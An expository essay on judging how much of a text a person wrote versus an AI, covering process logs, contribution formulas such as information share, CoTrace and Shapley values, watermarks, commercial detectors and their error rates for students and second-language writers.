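A log of how a text was written can reveal far more than the text itself. Grammarly's log includes sentences the author deleted, the names of websites they copied from and their prompts to chatbots, although an author who shares a report can leave out the replay. Keystroke timing can help identify the typist, and it also varies with stress and fatigue. MLA's *What is process tracking* (2024), from an American association of language and literature scholars, discusses whether such tracking is a form of surveillance or is closer to watching students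 write in class. Unlike a teacher watching a class, however, tracking software can keep a searchable copy of every sentence a student abandons.

Surveillance can also make the evidence less reliable. Ye points out that workers who expect a log to count against them will move to private tools. Ye also describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might take it as a sign of laziness. Compulsory logs there would probably record mostly the AI use that people didn't mind showing.

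Data protection law limits how organisations can record people's work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to collect personal data for a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when they no longer need it. It gives extra protection to biometric data, which can include typing patterns, when an organisation uses it to identify a person. It also restricts important decisions that software makes alone. Consent is a weak basis for logging coursework, because a student who would fail the course by refusing isn't choosing freely.

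The usual reply to these objections is to collect less. Condrey proposes rounding the intervals between keystrokes to multiples of 5 milliseconds. This changes a one-second pause by less than 0.5% but disturbs the fine timing that helps to identify a typist. Condrey modelled the gain in privacy but didn't measure it. Davalos and Zhang go further and suggest that logs with no text and with entries up to 45 seconds apart would be enough to flag wholesale pasting.

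But a log this coarse doesn't record individual pauses, which are the main evidence of retyping. An institution that wants to catch students copying from a phone therefore needs the most intrusive kind of log, and even that gives unreliable results. I don't think the intrusion is justified for most purposes.

Davalos and Zhang also want students to know in advance what the software records and to see the same timeline as their instructors. They want institutions to check a tool's error rates for different groups before using it, and to treat a flag only as a reason for a conversation. According to Turnitin, Clarity lets students see their writing report only if the instructor allows it, and nobody can see the report while the student is still drafting.

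### A minimal logging protocol

For ordinary coursework and professional reports, a modest log captures most of what is useful:

- **Before the work starts:** Tell the author what to keep, why, and who may read it. Ask whether they dictate, use assistive technology or draft elsewhere, and note the answer.
- **What to keep:** Save a version at the end of each session and whenever the draft passes between the person and the AI. Keep the prompts and replies, and the list of actions if an AI agent did some of the work. Add a line or two about any important decision made away from the screen. Leave out keystrokes, screen recordings and browsing history.
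- **Where to keep it:** The author should control access. Files on the author's own computer are easy to alter, so work with high stakes needs a service whose timestamps the author can't change.
- **How long:** Delete the log once the mark is final and the deadline for appeals has passed. Research and professional work may need a longer period, which the parties should agree at the start. For comparison, Grammarly stores a shared report for 12 months unless the user deletes it sooner.
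- **Who sees it:** The author and the assessor see the same record, and so does an appeal panel if there is one. Nobody should reuse it to measure productivity.

With reliable timestamps, such a log can prove that a passage existed on a certain date, that a particular request came before the AI's reply, or that the author rejected three suggestions and rewrote the fourth. If the thesis first appears in the AI's reply, that is strong evidence against the author's claim to have brought it to the conversation. If it first appears in the author's prompt, that is weaker evidence that the author came up with it, because they may have got it from another AI, a friend or a book. No log can prove that the author used no AI outside the log, or that they understood what they accepted.

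## Calculating shares of contribution from a record

A record of a long collaboration can contain hundreds of prompts and edits, and few assessors will read all of it. Researchers have proposed several formulas that turn such a record into a number, such as "the person contributed 40%". The formulas measure different things: how predictable the prompt makes the text, who set the goals, how much the person changed the AI's draft, or how much each partner improved the result.

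### The information share

Xie and colleagues take the drop in a text's surprisal once the model has the person's prompt, and divide it by the text's total surprisal:

φ = I(x;y) / I(y) = 1 − I(y|x) / I(y)

Here x is the prompt, meaning everything the person gave the AI, and y is the text the AI returned. I(y) is the total surprisal of the text without the prompt, and I(y|x) is the surprisal that remains when the prompt comes first. The difference, I(x;y), is the part of the surprisal that the prompt explains.

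Suppose a text carries 600 bits of surprisal on its own and 480 bits given a short prompt. The prompt accounts for 120 bits, so φ is 120/600, or 0.2. If the person had instead pasted in a full draft for the AI to polish, perhaps only 60 bits would remain, and φ would be 0.9.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items from each of four domains: news articles, abstracts of scientific papers, patent abstracts and poems. Language models wrote new versions from the full original, from a summary, from the title and (except for poems) from a subject of a few words. φ generally fell in that order in all four domains. The same pattern appeared when one model calculated the probabilities for text that another had written. This matters because services such as ChatGPT don't give users the probabilities behind their replies.

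Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of prompts and outputs and judged which of each pair had more human contribution. The majority judgment matched the ranking by φ on 95.93% of the pairs. All the pairs were chosen to differ in φ by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came where the difference was below 0.2. The result shows that φ can distinguish a polished draft from an article written from a headline, but it is much weaker evidence that a student who scores 0.55 contributed more than one who scores 0.50.

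Xie and colleagues also applied φ to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When one user pasted in a story and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in the second person, φ was 0.929. When another asked for a 50-word description of an animal half elephant and half mouse, φ was 0.161. Both numbers look sensible, although the first would be just as high if the user had copied the story from a website.

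The measure also depends on things the person may not control. φ fell when Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, and when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. This is right for a share of information, because the model supplied more of it, but it makes φ awkward as a measure of credit. Two students could type the same prompt and get different scores because one chatbot wrote more.

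A second version needs no prompt. It allows each token a fixed amount of surprisal that a plausible prompt could have left unexplained, and attributes the rest to the person:

minimum human share = 1 − (allowance per token) / (average surprisal per token)

For Llama-3, the allowance is about 0.8 bits, so a text that averages 1.6 bits per token scores 0.5. A text that averages less than 0.8 gets a negative score, which Xie and colleagues take to mean that an AI could have written it with little or no human input. This version agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs. It is also in effect a detector of AI text, and it separated human from AI text well on four standard collections, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.99.

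### Predictable text and human ideas

Xie and colleagues warn that information is not the same as creativity or originality. Suppose an editor has an AI write 16 drafts and picks the only one whose argument holds up. The choice isn't in the prompt, so φ doesn't count it. Counting it would add at most log₂16 = 4 bits, because four yes/no answers are enough to identify one draft out of 16. In a 600-bit text, that would raise the editor's share by less than one percentage point, and an editor who picked a draft at random would get the same increase.

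Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that meaningless text in a prompt can raise the score. They asked models to write news articles from headlines and to include eight arbitrary codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", which they listed in the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the codes raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller comparison, adding the codes raised the score more than replacing the headline with a summary of the article's key ideas did.

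Read as a share, the starting figure of 0.55 means that someone who supplied a headline contributed more than half of the article. Few people would agree, so φ may rank prompts sensibly without being a share in the ordinary sense.

Adding codes raises φ because φ is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by how surprising each part is. Amin and colleagues give an example in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. An article of 400 nats scores 0.40. Someone adds codes worth 100 nats. The prompt makes these codes almost certain, so they score 0.95. The codes are a tiny part of the text but account for a fifth of its surprisal, so the whole text now scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51.

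The score also depends on which prompt the evaluator has. Articles by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.85 when the recorded prompt contained the codes and 0.15 when it didn't, although the articles were identical. A teacher who sees only part of a conversation could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from an AI company that has all of it.

A reader would notice random codes in a news story, and Amin and colleagues gained little or nothing from subtler tricks, such as requiring rare words. But names, quotations and technical terms work the same way as the codes, and many honest prompts contain them. A student who pastes in a list of references could therefore score higher than one who supplies the argument.

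Pasted text creates a further problem that no improvement to the formula can solve. An outline in a student's prompt may have come from another chatbot. Suppose the student's true contribution is 0.8 if they wrote the outline and zero if the other chatbot did. An evaluator who sees only the logged conversation can limit the worst possible error to 0.4 by answering 0.4, and any other answer risks a larger error. Amin and colleagues prove that this kind of limit applies to every method that relies on the transcript alone. The typical error could be much smaller than the worst case where most people write their own prompts, but a low typical error is more useful to a researcher studying thousands of conversations than to a student accused of cheating.

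### Tracing who set the goals

CoTrace, the system that Kim and colleagues built, is closer to what a careful human reader would do with a chat log. Language models, mainly GPT-5.2, process the log in four steps:

1. Split each message into actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. Label each action "shaper" if it proposes goals, ideas or conditions, "executor" if it carries them out, and "other" if it does neither.
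2. List the requirements, meaning conditions that the result either meets or doesn't. In a travel plan, one might be "include a rest stop after lunch".
3. Score how strongly each action influenced each requirement. Direct influence, such as stating or changing the requirement, gets 4 or 5 points. Indirect influence, such as a remark that later led to the requirement, gets 1 to 3.
4. Add up the points for each party in each role.

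In the analyst example, suppose the AI suggests looking at when customers pay, which gets 3 points. The analyst does this, then tells the AI to argue that the company is overstating its sales, which gets 5. The analyst therefore has 5 of the 8 shaping points for that requirement, or 62.5%. The record supports the order of events, but the point values are a convention, and nothing shows that a good hint is worth three fifths as much as a decision.

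Kim and colleagues analysed 638 logs from five chat services, covering writing, programming, data analysis and planning. The models did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal shaping. They created about a third of the individual requirements in academic writing and nearly half in data analysis.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that CoTrace measures something about who is in charge. A language model played the user. When this user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70%, as it should if the share reflects goal setting.

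The evidence for the system's accuracy is reasonable but incomplete. One of the researchers checked samples of the output and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. The checks covered only what the system had extracted, so a decisive suggestion that it missed would not lower these figures.

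Kim and colleagues also corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, and the models' overall share of shaping changed by less than one percentage point. Random errors are fairly harmless in a total over 638 logs, but they could matter more in a single student's log. A judge that consistently favours one side could also matter more.

Changing the judge made a larger difference. With the requirements held fixed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores for how much users shaped their work had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's scores. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with GPT-5.2 was 0.63. When Llama-3.1-8B extracted the requirements itself, it traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Capable judges may roughly agree on which users shaped their work most, but a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

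In a user study, ten people planned trips with an AI, rated the contributions on a five-point scale, and then rated them again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Their ratings of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points on average. Nine said they noticed something new about the collaboration. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have moved their ratings towards CoTrace's numbers.

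One participant, who had used the AI's plan as a template and picked the options they wanted, complained that the system missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". A log can record that someone chose the second of five options, which φ can't, but it can't show how much thought went into the choice.

Kim and colleagues also asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to assess two students' chat logs using CoTrace. They saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100. Ye points out that tracing influence doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate or should reduce anyone's credit. A course needs a rule for deciding that before anyone assesses the logs.

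### Counting edits

Machine translation researchers have long needed to measure how much people change a program's output. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines the Translation Edit Rate as the smallest number of edits that turn the machine's output into a reference translation, divided by the length of the reference. In the human-targeted version, HTER, the reference is a person's correction of that output. If the corrected text has 200 words and differs from the machine's by 30 edits, HTER is 0.15.

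HTER is easy to calculate and needs only two versions of the text, but it partly measures the editor's habits. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared two groups who corrected machine translations. Experts in language technology had average HTER scores more than 10 points higher than people from the translation profession, perhaps because the translation group followed professional guidelines for this kind of editing. The higher scores probably don't mean that the technologists contributed more to the translation.

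The number of edits also doesn't show how much effort they took. *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes how translation researchers distinguish the number of edits from the time and thought they require. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites an earlier finding that HTER is a limited measure of mental effort and that editing time may be better. But editing time is also an imperfect measure of contribution, since a slow typist takes longer without contributing more.

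For essays, an evaluator also has to decide how to count deletions. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, has two measures that treat them differently. Suppose a student types 100 words, pastes in 900 from ChatGPT and deletes 500 of the pasted words. The Human Contribution Ratio is the student's share of the words that remain, which is 100/500, or 20%. The Human Edit Ratio is the student's share of all words added or deleted, with deletions of AI text counted as the student's work, which is 600/1,500, or 40%. Neither ratio includes the work of reading a passage carefully and deciding to keep it.

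Because *NIRVANA* counts words, it also gives students full credit for ChatGPT's argument if they retype it in different words. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much of a final text came from AI suggestions. One looks for matching sequences of words, and the other compares meanings, so it can catch reworded passages.

A single percentage can also leave out part of the human contribution. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, reports both the share of the AI's draft that was kept and the share of the final text that was new human work. If experts keep 18 of the AI's 20 sentences and add 20 of their own, retention is 90%, and human intervention is just over 50% because they wrote 20 of the final 38 sentences.

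Some contributions don't change the words at all. Audio description is spoken narration that tells blind and partially sighted viewers what a video shows. The person editing it may move a sentence to a gap in the dialogue or make the video pause for it. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, therefore propose a Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index. For each clip of narration, it scores how much of the AI's version survived:

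retention = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each item is scored from 0 (completely changed) to 1 (unchanged). The text score combines wording (50%), meaning (40%) and style (10%). The AI's overall share is the average retention, with longer clips counting for more. Deleted clips count as zero retention, and clips the person added count as entirely human. If someone keeps every word of a clip but moves it so far that its timing score falls to zero, they get 45% of the credit for that clip.

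In a study by Do and colleagues, 30 novices edited rough AI drafts made from a bare instruction and better ones made by a system that followed professional guidelines. The AI's share averaged 67% for the rough drafts and 93% for the better ones. It rose because the better drafts needed less repair, not because the editors had become less capable. Much of the difference came from deletions, which averaged 11.3 per session with the rough drafts and 1.1 with the better ones. Over four fifths of the deleted clips repeated content from other clips.

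The human share had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the time people spent, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for a plain count of changed characters. Its formula is much more complicated, and the designers chose the weights themselves.

The most useful correction in the study would have added very little to the human share, because it changed a single number and left the timing alone. In the AI's draft for a video about folding paper, the instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a turn of 90. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. A blind viewer who followed the uncorrected instruction would fold the paper wrongly.

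### Dividing the score between the partners

The Shapley value ignores words and messages and starts from the quality of the result. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies it to teams of AI models, explains it by imagining that the partners join one at a time. Each partner's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order. In the analyst example, the analyst scores 50 alone, the AI scores 70 alone, and together they score 80:

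| Order of joining | Analyst adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst first | 50 | 30 |
| AI first | 10 | 70 |
| Average | ½(50 + 10) = 30 | ½(70 + 30) = 50 |

The analyst gets 30 of the 80 points, or 37.5%. The two solo scores add up to 120, which is 40 more than the joint score, so the partners' abilities overlap by 40 points. Each partner's share is their solo score minus half of that overlap, or 20 points.

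Shapley proved that averaging over orders is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable partners get equal shares, a partner who never changes the score gets nothing, and when two tasks are combined, each partner's share is the sum of their shares from the separate tasks.

The rule gives sensible answers for the other two people in the example. The senior analyst, who scores 78 alone and 80 with the AI, gets 44 points. The trainee, who scores 20 alone and 72 with it, gets 11, despite having by far the largest uplift.

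The calculation assumes that the score is zero when neither partner takes part. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* includes this assumption in its definition of the problem, but it isn't always realistic. Suppose the firm's blank template, which neither partner wrote, would already score 20 for its standard tables and disclaimers. The shares then divide only the 60 points above that, as the general condition in *SAVOIR* (2026) implies. The analyst gets 20 and the AI 40, so the analyst's share falls from 37.5% to a third.

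The solo scores are also hard to obtain. Researchers can rerun AI models in every combination, but an analyst who has just written a report with an AI can't write it again as if for the first time, so the firm has to estimate the analyst's solo score from other reports or other analysts. The AI's solo score depends on instructions that somebody has to write. The calculation also treats every point as equally valuable, although going from 70 to 80 may be much harder than going from 40 to 50.

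Shapley shares can also credit an analyst who makes the report worse, a problem that grows as AI systems improve. Suppose a new model scores 85 alone, but the joint report still scores 80 because the analyst insists on some bad changes. The analyst's Shapley share is ½(50 − 5) = 22.5 points, because the rule averages the 50 points the analyst would score alone with the 5-point loss from adding the analyst to the AI. That may be a fair way to divide a bonus, but a firm deciding whether the task needs an analyst should look at the 5-point loss.

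### A case where the measures disagree

| Measure | What raises the person's share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Information share | Detailed or unusual material in the prompt | Who wrote that material, and choices between drafts |
| CoTrace | Stating goals and requirements in the chat | Decisions made outside the chat, and the thought behind a choice |
| Edit counts | Rewriting or deleting the AI's text | Checking a passage and rightly leaving it alone |
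| Shapley value | A higher score alone, or a larger gain over the AI alone | Who did what |

Suppose two analysts, Mira and Tom, write about the same company. Working alone, each analyst would score 50 and the AI would score 70. Mira tells the AI in one sentence to argue that late payments show overstated sales. She has it write 16 drafts, reads them all and submits the best one unchanged. The panel gives it 90. Tom pastes in twenty pages of the company's own publications and asks for a report. The AI proposes a thesis and an outline, and Tom accepts both and rewords most of the sentences. The panel gives his report 70.

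| Measure | Mira | Tom | Larger human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information share | Lower: one sentence explains little of the draft | Higher: pasted facts and phrases recur in the draft | Tom |
| CoTrace | High: she set the thesis | Low: the AI set the thesis and outline | Mira |
| Edit counts | Zero | High | Tom |
| Shapley value | 35 of 90 points | 25 of 70 points | Mira |

The information share result applies to the AI's draft before Tom edited it. If the firm calculated φ from his final text, his new wording would lower φ because it would be surprising even given the prompt.

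Most people would probably say that Mira contributed more, because her thesis improved the report. Tom could fairly reply that he wrote more of the words. A manager who chose the formula after seeing the results could justify rewarding either of them. An institution using a formula should therefore choose it in advance and label the result by what it counts, such as "share of requirements" or "share of words changed", instead of "human contribution".

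CoTrace's list of requirements, with the lines of chat behind each one, is probably the most useful output of these methods for decisions about one person. Tom has no practical way to dispute a score of 0.37, but he can dispute a quoted line by pointing to something the system overlooked.

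## Detecting AI text with watermarks and classifiers

Writers often keep no record of how a text was made, or won't share the one they have. Watermarks and detectors need only the finished text, and either can provide good evidence that an AI chose many of the words.

### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that influenced many later ones. The program repeats four steps for every token it generates:

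1. It converts the previous token into a number and uses this number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, called γ, for example half.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
4. It picks the next token using the new probabilities.

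In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", suppose that "the" (0.33) and "that" (0.08) are green, "all" and "your" are red, and δ is 2. The boost multiplies the weight of each green word by about 7.4, so the chance of a green word rises from 41% to 84%. But if the model gives a red word a 99% probability, the boost lowers it only to about 93%. This protects the quality of the text, but it makes the watermark weak in predictable text, such as computer code or a famous quotation.

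Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A human writer doesn't know the lists, so about a share γ of their tokens will be green by chance. The test compares the actual count with that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens, and z is how many standard deviations g is above its expected value. If 140 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5, z is (140 − 100)/√50, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which human text would exceed about three times in 100,000. In their own experiments on watermarked texts of 200 tokens, about 160 tokens were green on average, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

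The main advantage of a watermark over a detector is that its false positive rate can be calculated, whoever the writer is. Repetition can make this calculation wrong. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name fifty times would contain fifty green tokens from that pair alone, so the test should count each repeated pair only once.

### Watermarks in mixed text

Suppose a person replaces half of those 200 tokens with their own. The AI half has about 70 green tokens and the human half about 50, so g is 120 and z falls to 2.8, well below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this text would also flag about one human text in 400. With 400 tokens of the same mixture, z would rise back to 4.

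The result also depends on which tokens the person replaced. The calculation assumes that they replaced one continuous half. If they had replaced every second token instead, each remaining AI token would follow a human one, and the test would check it against the wrong list. The count would fall to about 100 and z to about zero, even though the AI still chose half the tokens.

Even a clear watermark doesn't show how much of a text the AI wrote. A count of 120 green tokens out of 200 could come from a text that is half AI, with 70% of the AI's tokens green, or from one that is entirely AI, with only 60% green because the subject left the model little choice. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that green-list counts alone cannot separate these cases. They showed that some other watermarks allow an estimate, because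 the test gives each token a value on a continuous scale instead of a colour. But the estimate is of the share of the text where the watermark survives, which could be close to 100% if someone asks an AI to polish their own essay and it outputs the whole essay again.

### SynthID-Text and the spread of watermarks in 2026

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates using its ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once. In each round, a secret key and the preceding text determine pseudo-random scores, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances until one is left. Someone with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether they are higher than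 expected by chance.

The method has a mode that favours a stronger signal and a "non-distortionary" mode that preserves quality. Nature Asia reports that an evaluation using about 20 million Gemini responses suggested the second mode doesn't make the text worse. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the watermark for text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024. Google DeepMind states elsewhere that the technique works on as few as three sentences and is more accurate on longer text.

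Two other large providers announced text watermarks in 2026, as new EU rules began to require machine-readable marking. In August, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, with an opt-in for developers who build on its models. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. It also says that access to detection starts with researchers, so a teacher who suspects that ChatGPT wrote an essay may have no way to check for the mark.

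A test for one company's watermark also cannot detect text from other companies' models. Southern's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* (2026) explains that text without a detectable Claude watermark may still be AI-generated, because it may come from another model or an older version of Claude, or be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to show up. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the watermarking step.

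### How companies train detectors

Detectors don't need the AI company's cooperation. The simplest kind flags text with low average surprisal. Most commercial detectors are now classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built detectors of this kind. They took abstracts published in a scientific journal before ChatGPT existed and had language models reduce each one to its key points, then rewrite it. They trained a small language model on 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. The trained model gives any new abstract a score, and they set the threshold for flagging an abstract at the level that would flag 1% of 30,925 other human abstracts.

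*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how Pangram, a commercial detector, also trains on AI texts that closely match human ones. Matching makes it harder for a classifier to rely on incidental differences, such as human texts being more often about football. The training concentrates on difficult examples, which Pangram says pushes false positives towards zero.

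### What independent tests found

Three tests from 2026 show how much the results depend on the kind of text. Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 pre-2022 passages by well-known writers and new passages by three leading models. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used published abstracts and AI versions of them. In the third test, Nakajima and Mizuno tried Pangram as well as their own detectors.

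| Text | Test | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts, 2013–15 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstracts, 2009–18 | Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% | not tested |
| AI, from a short prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| AI, imitating a given author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| AI abstract written from the article | Karr and colleagues | 97% | 84% |
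| Human abstract rewritten from its key points by AI | Nakajima and Mizuno | 20–94%, depending on the model | not tested |
| Human abstract polished by AI | Karr and colleagues | 64% | 38% |
| AI versions after a rewriting tool | Karr and colleagues | 2% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues' figures in the table are for abstracts from 2013–15.

The best commercial detectors very rarely flag human writing, and they catch nearly all text from someone who types a short prompt and submits the result. Some detectors are much worse. Originality.ai, the third detector in Epoch AI's test, flagged 10% of the human fiction. In an earlier comparison, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools in that study did worse on passages under 50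 words. BFI, which published the study, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

Detection gets much worse once the AI's usual wording changes. When Epoch AI gave models just five samples of an author's work, Pangram missed a quarter of the resulting scientific passages. Paraphrasing has a larger effect because it replaces the wording that detectors rely on, and enough of it also removes a watermark. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions of the abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, the two detectors missed at least 96% of them. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been unusable. Even so, someone who openly has an AI polish their own abstract is far more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises a generated one.

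Detectors also disagree outside laboratory tests. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), 108 of 500 news articles were labelled AI by Pangram but human by GPTZero, and nobody knows which detector was right.

### When a new model arrives

Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector can fail suddenly when a company releases a new model. They rewrote 4,000 abstracts with 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. For each of the 20 models with a predecessor, they trained a detector only on the earlier versions. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The same approach had caught over 99% of the rewrites by Meta's previous model.

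The two failures occurred where the new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. This suggests an easy check, which is to compare the words a new model tends to use with those of older models before relying on a detector's results for it.

Retraining fixes most of the problem but forces a choice between false positives and missed rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, and caught nearly every rewrite. But each detector produced its own false positives, and together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of models it was tested on. The version of Pangram that both Nakajima and Mizuno and Epoch AI tested was retired in September 2026.

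### Estimating how much an AI changed

A yes/no verdict describes joint work poorly. Some detectors also have a "mixed" label, but it is less reliable. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran Pangram and another detector on essays submitted by applicants to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was available. Pangram wrongly labelled at most 0.1% of the essays in any year "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as errors too raised the error rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

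Labelling each sentence as human or AI is also hard. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites work that tested detectors on the CoAuthor writing sessions. The detectors did poorly when passages were short, when the person and the AI often took turns, or when people had edited the AI's sentences. If an AI rephrases a person's whole paragraph, each sentence is the work of both.

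In *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the degree of human involvement in a text. They picked a random number of sentences from each of a set of real computer science abstracts and had ChatGPT write a new abstract based on those sentences. They scored each new abstract from 0 to 1 by how closely its meaning matched the prompt's. They then trained a second model to predict this score from the new abstract alone.

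Its predictions were within 0.15 of the score for 98.3% of new ChatGPT texts, but for only 69.7% of texts by Claude 3, whose texts were not in its training data. The score itself is also questionable. When ten people marked the words they thought a human had contributed to 55 texts, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the score. Like the information share φ, the score counts everything in the prompt as the person's own.

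*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an AI changed a human text. The researchers had language models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, from correcting mistakes to rewriting the whole text, and calculated how much each text's meaning and style had changed. They then trained a model, also called EditLens, to predict the amount of change without access to the original. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram.

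EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of a test set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the Pangram detector of the time. Its scores rose with each of five successive AI edits. When people edited AI text, the scores fell in 88.9% of cases, so they reflected the AI's involvement and not just editing in general.

Thai and colleagues also applied Grammarly's standard editing commands to human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. That order makes sense for a measure of how much a text changed, but it would be odd for a measure of contribution, because a good summary contains only ideas from the original, while the AI may add its own ideas when told to "Make it more detailed."

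A single score can also hide different kinds of editing, so *MixDetect* (2026) estimates both how much of the text the AI edited and how heavily, then multiplies the two to get an overall score. A score of 0.2 could mean that the AI lightly adjusted every sentence (100% of the text at an intensity of 0.2) or completely rewrote a fifth of the text (20% at an intensity of 1). A teacher might allow the light adjustments but forbid the rewriting, particularly if the rewritten part contains the main argument.

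### From error rates to accusations

Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays break a university's rule on AI, and a detector catches 90% of them, or 180. The number of false accusations depends on how many of the other 800 essays it flags:

| False positive rate | False accusations | Total flags | Share of flagged students who followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 188 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 220 | 18% |

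These figures assume that the 800 essays contain no AI text. But many universities let students polish their writing with AI, and detectors often flag polished text. Suppose 100 of the 800 students had an AI improve the prose of their own essays, as the rule allows, and the detector flags 64% of these, the rate Karr and colleagues found for Pangram on older abstracts. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector also flags seven of the 700 essays with no AI text. Then 71 of the 251 flagged students, or 28%, followed the rule. The real figure could be lower, because Karr and colleagues asked for rewritten prose and not just corrected grammar. But a very low false positive rate on human text doesn't protect students who use AI in permitted ways.

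Errors also add up over many essays. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged 0.1–0.3% of essays each year, but about 0.8% of applicants, who each submitted at least five. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

Detectors are better suited to estimating AI use across a group than to deciding whether a particular person cheated. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence. A false positive rate below 1% hardly affects that estimate.

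### Second-language writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts the experiment and gives a likely explanation. The flagged essays used more predictable words, which those detectors treated as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though they now contained AI text. Simplifying the American essays caused the detectors to flag more of them.

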